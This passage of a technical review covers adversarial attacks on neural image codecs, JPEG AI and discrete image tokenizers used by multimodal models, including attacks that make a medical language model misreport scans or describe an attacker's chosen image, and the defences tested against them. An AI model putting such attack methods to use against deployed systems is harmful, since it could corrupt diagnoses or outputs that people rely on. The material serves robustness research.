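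The network compresses its inputs, one for each class, into a narrow layer where each class has its own vector. The best perturbation for making the network prefer class k to class j changes each input in proportion to the dot product of its class's vector with w_k − w_j, where w_k and w_j are the vectors of classes k and j. Projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbations without using this formula. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions.

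The researchers also varied the number of classes and dimensions. The table shows accuracy under attack, which counts ordinary mistakes too.

| Narrow layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls along each row, but this could be partly because adding classes makes the task harder. Comparing the rows is more convincing, because the network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2 per cent accuracy, while the one with only six classes in two dimensions kept 31 per cent. This is good causal evidence that crowding makes this small network vulnerable.

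The toy autoencoder also suggests why an attack on one network often works on another. Rotating all the arrows together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same weak directions. When the training data made neighbouring classes active together, separate training runs produced nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred. When the classes were independent, the arrangements differed, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred.

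Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that changes the classification from truck to car also shifts the scores for horse, ship and the other classes, and they used the overlaps in the narrow layer to predict these shifts. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. This difference is partly arithmetic, because an attack on a two-dimensional layer can change only two numbers, and those two determine the shifts in all ten scores.

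Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap between class arrows from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6 to 89.1 per cent, but accuracy under attack with a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. The attacks therefore broke about 80 per cent of the correct classifications in the narrow network and 85 per cent in the wide one. If overlap were the main weakness, the wide network should have been much harder to attack. Stevinson and colleagues take the result as a sign that vulnerability is not just a side effect of low capacity. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The result also suggests that overlap in this layer affects the form of an attack more than its chance of success, though earlier layers may contain superposition that the experiment did not change.

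Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition varies with robustness in real networks. They compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, adversarially trained at different strengths on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. To estimate superposition, they used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a network's activations from a few entries in a long list of directions. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, as one would expect if fewer features shared dimensions. Projected gradient descent attacks also raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351.

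This evidence is weaker than the toy result because Gorton and Lewis could vary the robustness of ResNet18 but not its superposition. The reconstruction error is also an indirect measure of superposition. If the activations of a robust network vary mainly along a few directions, a sparse autoencoder may reconstruct them more easily even if the features overlap just as much. Researchers have also found that small edits to a text can change the concept readings of sparse autoencoders trained on language-model activations.

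Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate the effective number of features per neuron. They found that adversarial training could raise or lower this number, which conflicts with a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. The number as much as doubled on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60 per cent on tasks with ten. It tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones. In the deeper layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it rose up to fourfold.

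The fall that Gorton and Lewis inferred on ImageNet, a much harder task, may fit this pattern. But if a network can become more robust while storing more features, its vulnerability cannot depend only on the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training may instead rearrange the features so that their overlaps do less harm, as the unexpectedly robust toy models also suggest.

### Fragile patterns in the data

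A rival account attributes the weakness to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that help predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for using them. The paper calls these patterns useful but non-robust features, because a small perturbation can reverse them.

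To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, and relabelled it with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, who might see a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the new labels at random, it scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on the visible objects would have learned to give wrong answers. The new classifier still scored 43.7 per cent. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

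Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both tests and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. They also found many attacks that do not seem to use such patterns. For each successful attack on a classifier, they measured how much the altered image changed the output of four copies trained from different random starting points. A pattern that really predicts the label should affect the copies too. With a budget of 1/255, 64 per cent of successful attacks moved the copies' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, compared with 0.2 per cent with a budget of 8/255. Very small perturbations thus often exploit quirks of one trained network, while larger ones mostly exploit patterns that other networks have also learned.

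The superposition account is compatible with the relabelling result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with its target, and that a new network can learn from this mixture. The two accounts differ more clearly about a network with room to represent every feature separately. Interference would disappear, but a classifier would still rely on any faint pattern that predicted the label.

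Each account works without the other in at least one simple model. The features in the pentagon are not fragile on their own, because giving each of the five its own dimension would remove the extra sensitivity without changing the data. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds without compressing them. Like the linear flow that Pope and colleagues attacked, it is most sensitive along the directions in which the data vary least, and this alone makes it vulnerable.

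## Learned image compression and JPEG AI

A neural codec is an autoencoder that compresses images. It works much like the shared VAE in the kitten scenario of 2017, but it also turns the latent code into a string of bits. Neural codecs handle full-size photographs, so attacking them tests whether the weaknesses of small VAEs persist in systems built for everyday use.

### From image to file

Compression and decompression take four steps:

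1. The encoder maps the image x to a latent code y.
2. The codec rounds each number in y to the nearest integer, which gives ŷ.
3. An entropy model assigns a probability to every possible integer, and a coder uses these probabilities to write ŷ as bits. A value with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a value with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10.
4. The receiver recovers ŷ exactly from the bits, and the decoder turns it into the reconstruction x̂.

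Training minimises R + λD, where R is the expected number of bits, D is the reconstruction error and λ sets the balance between them. Rounding would block the gradients, so training adds random noise between −½ and ½ instead. The result is a VAE whose encoder adds noise of a fixed width, with the file size in place of the KL penalty.

The simplest entropy model, the factorised model, uses the same distributions for every image. Other models compress ordinary images into smaller files by predicting the numbers in ŷ better. A hyperprior model stores a small second code ẑ in the file and uses it to predict a separate Gaussian for each number in ŷ. A context model also uses the numbers it has already decoded.

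JPEG AI is the first international standard for end-to-end neural image compression, and comes from the committee behind the original JPEG. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) cites JPEG AI's core coding system as International Standard ISO/IEC 6048-1:2025. The codec has a base mode and a slower high mode with a more complex decoder. *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI* (Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues, 2024) found that JPEG AI needed less than half as many bits as a 2018 neural codec for the same quality, as measured by VMAF, a score designed to match human judgement.

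### Damaging the picture

An attacker can damage the decoded picture or inflate the file. Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, studied the first kind of attack. They searched for an altered image x* whose reconstruction x̂* is as far as possible from the original reconstruction:

maximise ‖x̂* − x̂‖² / N, subject to ‖x* − x‖² / N < ε

N is the number of values in the image, and ε is 0.0001, which allows a root-mean-square change of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps.

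The damage was measured in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the squared output change divided by the squared input change. At 0 dB the output change is the same size as the input change, at 20 dB it is ten times as large, and below 0 dB it is smaller.

All eight neural codecs tested amplified the attacks, by 10 to 21 dB on average, which multiplies their length by about 3 to 11. Random noise of the same size shrank. The networks therefore stretch a few directions strongly while damping most others, as the singular-value account of adversarial examples predicts.

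Chen and Ma also recorded the range of each latent channel over 10,000 training images. The codes of attacked images went far outside these ranges in some channels, especially those that natural images hardly use. This is evidence for empty regions in the latent space as well as steepness, and an attack that only has to maximise damage is likely to push codes into those regions.

One defence was to fine-tune the codecs on attacked images for 1,000 rounds. Another was to compress eight flipped and rotated versions of each image and keep the one with the smallest error, which the sender can measure because it has the original. The table shows the average amplification in decibels.

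| Codec | No defence | Fine-tuned | Best of eight versions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised (2016) | 17.3 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| Hyperprior (2018) | 13.8 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Context model (2018) | 12.7 | 8.9 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| Context model with attention (2020) | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 9.1 |

Even with both defences, the codecs made perturbations more than 2.5 times as long. Fine-tuning with ε = 0.0001 left ordinary compression about as efficient as before. Raising ε to 0.001 gave more protection but made compression noticeably less efficient, particularly at high bitrates.

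### Inflating the file

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *MALICE*, attacked the file size instead, which could exhaust someone's storage or bandwidth. They maximised the entropy model's own estimate of the number of bits:

maximise R(ŷ*) + R(ẑ*), subject to a limit on the l2 length of the perturbation

Factorised codecs have no second code, so the second term disappears. The limit allowed a root-mean-square change of up to 7 brightness steps, almost three times Chen and Ma's limit. In the worst case, the average file size for a 768-by-512 photograph grew from about 5.5 to 306 kilobytes.

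Liu and colleagues also built a simple network that imitates classical JPEG, attacked it, and compressed the altered images with other codecs. The table shows how many times larger the files became, as a range over the quality settings. For transferred attacks, the table uses the most successful version at each setting.

| Codec | Direct attack | Transferred attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
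| Factorised | 1.6–2.5 | 1.2–1.5 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Hyperprior | 3.5–32.7 | 1.3–1.9 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Context model | 17.1–56.3 | 1.4–1.9 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Classical JPEG | not tested | 1.3–1.5 | not tested |

The codecs with better entropy models were generally easier to attack. A plausible reason is that values take many bits to store when a confident prediction is wrong. If a hyperprior model predicts a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, storing a 0 takes about half a bit, but storing a 3 takes about 22. With a standard deviation of 3, the same values take about 2.9 and 3.6 bits. An attacker can therefore inflate the file by moving codes to values with low predicted probability, even if the encoder is not very steep. Chen and Ma also found that the codes of attacked images diverged from the entropy model's predictions.

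Attention modules, which let a network give more weight to some parts of an image, seem to make only some codecs more robust. Liu and colleagues thought that attention improved robustness, and among the context-model codecs, the one with attention did produce files that grew less under attack. But adding attention to the factorised codec made its files grow slightly more at all six quality settings.

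### How JPEG AI compares

Kovalev and colleagues tested three development versions of JPEG AI alongside nine other families of neural codecs. They used six attacks, a random-noise baseline and several losses, including the distance between an altered image and its own reconstruction. Their main measure was

Q(x, C(x)) − Q(x′, C(x′))

where C(x) is the codec's output for x, x′ is the altered image, and Q is a similarity score such as VMAF. This is the loss of fidelity: how much less faithfully the codec reproduces the altered image than the original. Chen and Ma's measure instead compares the two reconstructions with each other, so results from the two studies are not interchangeable.

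JPEG AI was relatively robust. Version 6.1 was more robust than 5.1, and the base mode was more robust than the high mode. CDC, a codec that uses a diffusion model as its decoder, was the least robust. Attacks on one version of JPEG AI often worked on others, so an attacker may not need the exact version that a target uses.

These tests may overstate JPEG AI's robustness. To simplify the gradients, Kovalev and colleagues optimised the attacks against its core network alone, then also tested the altered images on the full codec with its extra filters. An adaptive attack on the full codec might do more damage.

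*NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2025; latest revision March 2026), by an overlapping team, later tested version 7.1 and reported both kinds of measure. The table shows some of the results in VMAF points, averaged over attacks and bitrates. Amplification here is the similarity between the two inputs minus the similarity between their reconstructions.

| Codec | Amplification | Loss of fidelity |
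|---|---|---|
| Context model (2018) | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Factorised (2018 version) | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| JPEG AI, high mode | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| JPEG AI, base mode | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| HiFiC, trained like a GAN | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| CDC, with a diffusion decoder | 40.1 | 23.9 |

JPEG AI's high mode ranked sixth of 13 codecs on amplification but third on loss of fidelity, and this time it did better than the base mode. The results also depend on the similarity score. From the lowest to the highest bitrate, the high mode's amplification fell from 16.9 to 1.4 points when measured by VMAF, but rose when measured by SSIM, another common similarity score. So JPEG AI is clearly more robust than the codecs with generative decoders, but not clearly better than simpler codecs from 2018.

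The 2018 context model was the most robust codec in the table but the most vulnerable to attacks on file size, in line with Liu and colleagues' results. Across all codecs, larger networks tended to be easier to attack, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Size may not be the cause, because larger networks also tend to preserve more fine detail, including the perturbation.

Some failures need no attacker. Bychkov and colleagues show an ordinary photograph on which JPEG AI produced artefacts much like those from an attack.

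### Defences and fainter attacks

In the 2024 study, flipping or shifting the image before compression and reversing the change afterwards gave JPEG AI some protection. Bychkov and colleagues compared nine defences, and two purification methods, DiffPure and DISCO, were among the strongest. DiffPure adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model, while DISCO rebuilds the image with another network. Both can introduce new errors. Even on attacked images, an undefended codec often gave better quality for its file size.

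Flipping the image also did well as a defence, which is suspicious because an attacker who knows that the codec always flips the image can optimise the perturbation through the flip and should succeed about as often as before. Bychkov and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive, but they explain the benefit of flipping by saying that perturbations do not transfer to the flipped image, which suggests that the attacks did not fully account for the defence.

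Kalmykov and colleagues made the input changes much fainter. They used a wavelet transform to split the image into coarse and fine detail, then placed most of the perturbation where the existing detail was weak. On one codec from 2020, the altered photographs differed from the originals by a root-mean-square 0.4 brightness steps, but the reconstructions were off by about 14. Smooth images were the most vulnerable. The published attack procedure does not round pixel values to whole brightness steps, as saving an ordinary image file does. Rounding would erase or alter much of such a faint perturbation, so the attack may work less well on saved files. The experiments did not include JPEG AI.

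### Why classical JPEG behaves differently

Classical JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and writes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns. These patterns are mutually perpendicular and have length 1, so the transform is orthonormal. It only rotates the vector of pixel values, possibly with a reflection, and the decoder reverses this. All the transform's singular values are therefore 1, and without rounding, a perturbation of length 0.1 would change the output by exactly 0.1, whatever its direction.

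Rounding complicates this. If JPEG rounds a coefficient to multiples of 10, then 4.9 becomes 0 and 5.1 becomes 10, so a tiny change can have a much larger effect. But rounding never moves a coefficient by more than half a step, and this limits the total damage:

‖C(x′) − C(x)‖ ≤ ‖C(x′) − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ + ‖x − C(x)‖

If JPEG rounds every coefficient with a step of 10, the first and last terms are each at most 5 brightness levels per pixel (root mean square) for any image. Under Chen and Ma's budget of about 2.5 levels, the two reconstructions can therefore differ by at most about 12.5. A neural codec has no comparable limit on the first term, because training keeps the error low only for images like those in the training set. Chen and Ma's highest measured average amplification corresponds to a difference of about 27 levels. JPEG's limit is looser at low quality settings, where the rounding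 steps are larger. This calculation also ignores JPEG's colour processing.

Chen and Ma also compressed the same images 50 times in a row. The neural codec's output developed severe distortions like those from attacks, while JPEG's did not. But Chen and Ma did not run their distortion attack on JPEG, and neither did the two JPEG AI studies, so the evidence that JPEG resists such attacks is indirect.

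One of the eight neural codecs, InvCompress, used an invertible network as its main transform, yet it still amplified attacks by 13 dB. Chen and Ma suspected that the additional nonlinear layers around that network caused this. But invertibility alone would not prevent the problem, as the attacks on normalizing flows showed, because the protection comes from preserving distances.

JPEG's orthonormal transform explains much less about file size. Liu and colleagues' transferred attacks came from a network that imitates JPEG, so they should have worked well on it, but they enlarged JPEG files by no more than about half. The factorised neural codec's files grew by a similar amount, even though nothing forces its transform to preserve distances, so the entropy model seems to matter more for file size.

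An encoder that preserves distances also avoids the opposite fault of shrinking large differences. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) altered one image until its compressed file was identical to that of an unrelated image. The attack worked every time on two factorised codecs at the three lowest quality settings, never on any codec at the fifth setting or above, and never on JPEG. The perturbations were not small, but the altered images still looked more like their originals than like the targets.

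For encoders whose output is normalised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Madden and colleagues derived a limit of √2 · C on the per-pixel distance between two images that compress to the same file. C, the largest factor by which the encoder shrinks the distance between any two images, is 1 for an orthonormal transform. But if the latent code has fewer numbers than the image, some different images must share exactly the same code, so C is infinite and the formula sets no limit.

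## Discrete image tokenizers in multimodal models

A discrete image tokenizer replaces each latent vector with an entry from a learned list, whereas a neural codec rounds each number in its latent code to the nearest integer. The replacement lets a language model process a picture much as it processes words. Multimodal models use these tokenizers to classify pictures, answer questions about them and generate new ones. Several researchers expected the replacement to make models more robust because it discards small differences between vectors.

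### Codebooks and cells

The encoder of a tokenizer turns an image x into T latent vectors, h₁(x) to h_T(x). A quantiser compares each vector with the entries e₁, e₂, … of the codebook and keeps only the index of the nearest one:

qᵢ = argminₖ ‖hᵢ(x) − eₖ‖

This index is the token. TiTok, a tokenizer used in several experiments below, encodes a 256×256-pixel image as 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, so each token takes 13 bits and the whole image takes 208 bytes. Any model that uses the tokens looks up the corresponding codebook entries and receives no other information about the image.

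The codebook divides the latent space into cells, one around each entry, and all vectors in a cell become the same token. If two entries lie at 0 and 1 on a line, the boundary between their cells is at 0.5. A vector at 0.1 can move almost 0.4 towards the boundary without changing the token.

*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes discrete tokens as "invariant under small perturbations". Adding them to image classifiers improved accuracy on sketches, stylised pictures and corrupted photographs, though these are mostly natural changes, not attacks. *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that quantising an agent's observations greatly reduces the space of possible attacks.

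Santhirasekaram, Kori and colleagues (2022) showed in *Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation* that a vector lying exactly on its codebook entry keeps its token after any shift shorter than half the distance to the nearest other entry. In their network for outlining organs in medical scans, random noise of up to 30 per cent hardly changed the quantised codes. They left adversarial perturbations to future work.

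Real vectors rarely lie on a codebook entry. If the entries are at 0 and 1, a vector at 0.49 crosses the boundary after moving slightly more than 0.01, and its replacement jumps from 0 to 1. Quantisation therefore removes small changes near the middle of a cell but magnifies those near the edge that cross into another cell. Santhirasekaram and colleagues found that their codebook entries were very unevenly spaced, so some cells absorb much smaller changes than others. If small changes to the input move the encoder's output a long way, an attacker can push a vector across many cells, however wide they are.

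### An attack that ignores the codebook

Within a cell, a small change to the vector has no effect on the token, so the quantiser passes no useful gradient back to an attacker. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, avoided this problem by attacking the vectors before quantisation:

maximise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖², subject to an l∞ budget on δ

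This is the same untargeted latent attack used against VAEs. It needs the encoder but not the codebook, the image's label or the model that uses the tokens.

For comparison, they also ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that uses the correct label and optimises the perturbation through the whole system. They passed gradients through the quantiser with a straight-through estimator, which quantises as usual in the forward pass but treats the quantiser as the identity function in the backward pass.

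AutoAttack broke both of the classifiers tested. FuseLIP, which represents images and text together and uses TiTok's tokens, correctly classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes. Its accuracy fell to 2.6 per cent at a budget of 2/255 and 0.0 per cent at 4/255. The accuracy of UniTok, a tokenizer with eight codebooks that can also classify images by comparing them with text, fell from 67.3 per cent on ImageNet to 0.0 per cent at 2/255.

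The label-free attack also reduced UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.0 per cent at 2/255. It was much weaker against FuseLIP, which classified 70.5 per cent of the Imagenette pictures correctly at 2/255 and 37.6 per cent at 4/255. It was also much weaker against a language model that answers questions about images using UniTok's tokens. On one standard set of questions, the model's accuracy fell from 73.2 to 43.9 per cent under the label-free attack at 2/255, and to 14.4 per cent when the attacker used the correct answers. An attacker with access only to the tokenizer can therefore break some systems with very faint changes, but knowing the task can help a great deal.

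Bhagwatkar and colleagues also decoded the attacked codes into pictures. TiTok's reconstructions were the most distorted. FlexTok, which can use more or fewer tokens per image, still produced clearly recognisable subjects, although classifiers that used its tokens failed about as badly. They judged the pictures by eye from a few examples, and suspected that a structural difference between the tokenizers explained the results but did not identify it.

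An attacker can also pull an image's vectors towards those of another image. If all the tokens matched, a model that receives only tokens could not tell the two images apart. The match does not need to be perfect. In the published examples, a multimodal model described the attacker's chosen picture instead of the one it was given, although the attack did not use the language model.

### Retraining the encoder

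Bhagwatkar and colleagues then made the tokenizers more robust by retraining only their encoders. For each training image, a ten-step label-free attack finds a damaging perturbation. Training then adjusts the encoder's weights θ to reduce

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ^θ(x + δ) − hᵢ^orig(x)‖²

where h^orig is the original encoder. The new encoder thus learns to give the altered image the vectors that the old one gave the clean image. The codebook, the decoder and any language model stay as they were, so the new encoder can replace the old one directly. Cells help here, because a vector only has to land in the right cell to produce the right token.

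The table shows accuracy in per cent after one pass through ImageNet, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Budget in training | FuseLIP, Imagenette: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | UniTok, ImageNet: no attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not retrained | 93.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 91.8 | 63.6 | 36.6 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 10.5 |
| 8/255 | 89.6 | 69.0 | 48.8 | 58.3 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
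| 12/255 | 87.0 | 71.4 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 25.6 |
| 16/255 | 83.4 | 66.6 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 32.1 | 23.6 |

Training at 4/255 reduced UniTok's accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.4 percentage points. Training at 12/255 reduced it by 17 points, and at 16/255 accuracy was lower both with and without an attack.

Retraining did not change the codebook or its cells, so the improvement must come from the encoder, which no longer moves the vectors as far or in such harmful directions. This is good evidence that the encoder's steepness was a major part of the problem.

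Retraining the encoder without labels also keeps it useful for other tasks. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained TiTok and a classifier together on attacked Imagenette pictures, the result was more robust on Imagenette. But when FuseLIP used the jointly trained tokenizer, its accuracy on two image retrieval tasks fell from over 60 per cent to 32 and 15 per cent, even without an attack. With the label-free method, its accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent.

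The measured robustness of the retrained encoders depends on the attack used. For the UniTok model trained at 8/255, the label-free attack at 2/255 did not reduce ImageNet accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced it from 58.3 to 40.3 per cent.

Even AutoAttack may be too weak here, because the straight-through estimator ignores where the codebook entries lie. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan found the same problem in audio in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026). They passed attacked recordings through a neural audio codec before speech recognition, to see whether compression would remove the perturbation. These codecs use a series of codebooks, each encoding the error left by the previous one. Against an attack that ignored the codec, a medium number of codebooks gave the fewest transcription errors.

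Prescott and colleagues then attacked the whole system. A straight-through attack overestimated the system's robustness, so they replaced the nearest entry, during the search only, with a weighted average of all entries. The weight of an entry at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/τ). For two entries at squared distances of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 when τ is 1, and almost exactly 1 and 0 when τ is 0.1. τ starts large, so that the gradient reflects the positions of several entries, and gradually decreases during the search. With this attack, the advantage of a medium number of codebooks largely disappeared. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not try such an attack on their retrained tokenizers, so the accuracies in the table may be too high.

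### Crossing a boundary or going far beyond it

The number of changed tokens does not predict whether an attack succeeds, although it should if crossing cell boundaries caused the damage. At 4/255, the label-free attacks that failed to fool FuseLIP changed about 126 of the 128 tokens on average, compared with 127 for the successful ones.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, investigated this with two label-free attacks that push each vector towards the nearest cell boundary. The attacks differ only in that the control attack stops rewarding movement once the token has changed, while the pushing attack continues to reward it. With entries at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, a vector that starts near 0 might end up just past 0.5 under the control attack and close to 3 under the pushing attack, but both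 would count as one changed token.

The experiments tested four tokenizers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and close-ups of skin lesions. VQ-16 has a single learned codebook. UniTok and MedITok use the same eight-codebook design, but MedITok was trained on medical images. The fourth uses finite scalar quantisation (FSQ), which rounds each coordinate to one of a few fixed levels instead of using a learned codebook.

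In the token path, a simple linear classifier read the tokens' codebook entries and made a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ranking is reversed. The table shows averages over the three kinds of image at a budget of 2/255. The distances are comparable only within a row because each tokenizer has its own scale.

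| Tokenizer | Tokens changed: control | Tokens changed: pushing | Distance: control | Distance: pushing | AUC: no attack | AUC: control | AUC: pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 97% | 98% | 35.9 | 75.3 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 99% | 99% | 21.6 | 50.2 | 0.919 | 0.868 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 99% | 99% | 11.3 | 22.8 | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | 97% | 81% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.855 | 0.764 | 0.769 |

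On MedITok, both attacks changed nearly every token, but only the pushing attack ruined the diagnosis. Under that attack, the AUC was 0.239, well below chance, even though the attack did not use the labels. One possible reason is that pushing vectors away from their starting points tends to move both healthy and diseased images towards the opposite diagnosis.

The contrast was even sharper on LLaVA-Med, a medical language model that answers questions about images, which it received through MedITok in this test. Loughzali and colleagues asked it what kind of scan each image was and which body part it showed, and kept the 99 cases that the model answered correctly without an attack.

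| Budget | Pushing: tokens changed | Pushing: still correct | Control: tokens changed | Control: still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% | 59% | 99.5% | 96% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% | 13% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 98% |

Random noise at 8/255 changed 75 per cent of the tokens, but 98 per cent of the answers stayed correct. At the smallest budget, the pushing attack changed almost all the tokens, but most answers were still correct. As the budget grew, the distance moved rose from 50.6 to 71.3 and accuracy fell sharply.

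The control attack did more harm on harder questions. At 8/255, it lowered the model's accuracy at recognising diabetic eye disease from 85 to 70 per cent, and at telling malignant from benign skin lesions from 80 to 60 per cent. With 20 images per question, these drops are three and four answers. The pushing attack lowered both accuracies to 40 per cent. Of the images it had first answered correctly, the model under this attack reported disease in all seven healthy retinas and called all six malignant lesions benign.

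A model can tolerate a change in nearly every token because neighbouring entries in a codebook often mean almost the same thing. In *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the tokens of an image with those of nearby entries. With replacements up to about the twelfth-nearest entry, the decoded picture looked nearly identical to the source, although the squared pixel error rose from 0.076 to 0.104.

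Julian, Beeson and colleagues (2025) give an even more extreme example in *Finite Scalar Quantization Enables Redundant and Transmission-Robust Neural Audio Compression*. They trained a second, smaller encoder to work with the existing quantiser and decoder of an audio codec that uses FSQ. The two encoders chose the same token only 2 per cent of the time, yet the reconstructed speech was about equally good. Each token combines eight rounded coordinates, so a difference in any one changes the token. The encoders agreed on 53 per cent of the coordinates, and 93 per cent of the coordinates were at most one level apart.

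Distance therefore explains the damage much better than the number of changed tokens does, but not completely. On VQ-16, the pushing attack also doubled the distance but did little harm. VQ-16's quantiser rescales vectors to a common length before comparing them, while the attack worked on the vectors before this rescaling, so some of the movement may not have affected the tokens.

The direction in which the vectors move probably matters too. Averaged over the three datasets, the pushing attack at a budget of 0.5/255 moved MedITok's vectors by 16.2 and lowered the AUC to 0.827. The control at 2/255 moved them further, by 21.6, but the AUC was 0.868. If only distance mattered, the AUC should have been lower under the control. The gap is small, though, for a test with 256 images per dataset and no confidence intervals.

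FSQ does not provide a clear test. Loughzali and colleagues had to adapt the attacks to its fixed rounding thresholds, and both versions moved the vectors about equally far and did about equal damage. Without an attack, FSQ also performed worse than the other tokenizers on some datasets.

### Why the two paths fail differently

A system can also decode the tokens into a picture and pass it to an ordinary image classifier. Loughzali and colleagues call this the reconstruction path. They attacked it by using the correct diagnosis and following the gradient back through the classifier, decoder, quantiser and encoder. The table shows the AUC at 2/255 for this supervised attack and for the label-free pushing attack.

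| Tokenizer | Reconstruction path: no attack | Reconstruction path: supervised | Reconstruction path: pushing | Token path: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.762 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.764 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.780 |

The supervised attack destroyed the reconstruction path on every tokenizer but left the token path fairly usable. The pushing attack did the reverse on MedITok. Loughzali and colleagues call this path-dependence.

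This effect can occur even when the code has only two coordinates. Suppose the image classifier's score is 100 times the first coordinate, and the linear classifier's score equals the second. A supervised attack on the reconstruction path can change the image classifier's score by 10 by moving the first coordinate by just 0.1, which leaves the linear classifier's score unchanged. If the second coordinate is more sensitive to changes in the input, a label-free attack might move it by 5. This changes the linear classifier's score by 5 but doesn't affect the image classifier's score.

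A direct attack on the image classifier, without any tokenizer, reduced its AUC to 0.00 at every budget. The decoder therefore only has to reproduce a faint pattern to mislead the image classifier, and the tokens can still carry most of the information the linear classifier needs.

The two failures are not quite opposites, however. On VQ-16, the supervised attack damaged the token path more than the pushing attack did (0.762 against 0.836), and on UniTok the difference was small. The supervised attack was aimed only at the reconstruction path, so these results don't show that the token path is generally safe from supervised attacks. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues aimed supervised attacks at classifiers that read tokens, those classifiers failed completely. In examples with UniTok, the altered image was misclassified, but its reconstruction still looked like the original and was classified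 correctly. An attack mostly breaks the path it is optimised for, so a tokenizer's robustness score means little unless the attack and the path are specified.

The comparison between UniTok and MedITok also shows that a more accurate model can be less robust. Without an attack, MedITok had the higher AUC on the token path, but the pushing attack reduced its AUC by 74 per cent and UniTok's by 21 per cent. Medical training may have made MedITok's representation more sensitive, but other differences in training could also be responsible.

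### Six defences

Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences: random pixel noise, quantiser noise with a majority vote over repeated runs, a retrained encoder, a retrained decoder, and two combinations of these. The table shows the AUC for MedITok under the pushing attack at 8/255, with 128 images per dataset.

| Defence | Reconstruction path | Token path |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.947 | 0.913 |
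| None | 0.697 | 0.104 |
| Pixel noise | 0.889 | 0.828 |
| Noise at the quantiser | 0.719 | 0.105 |
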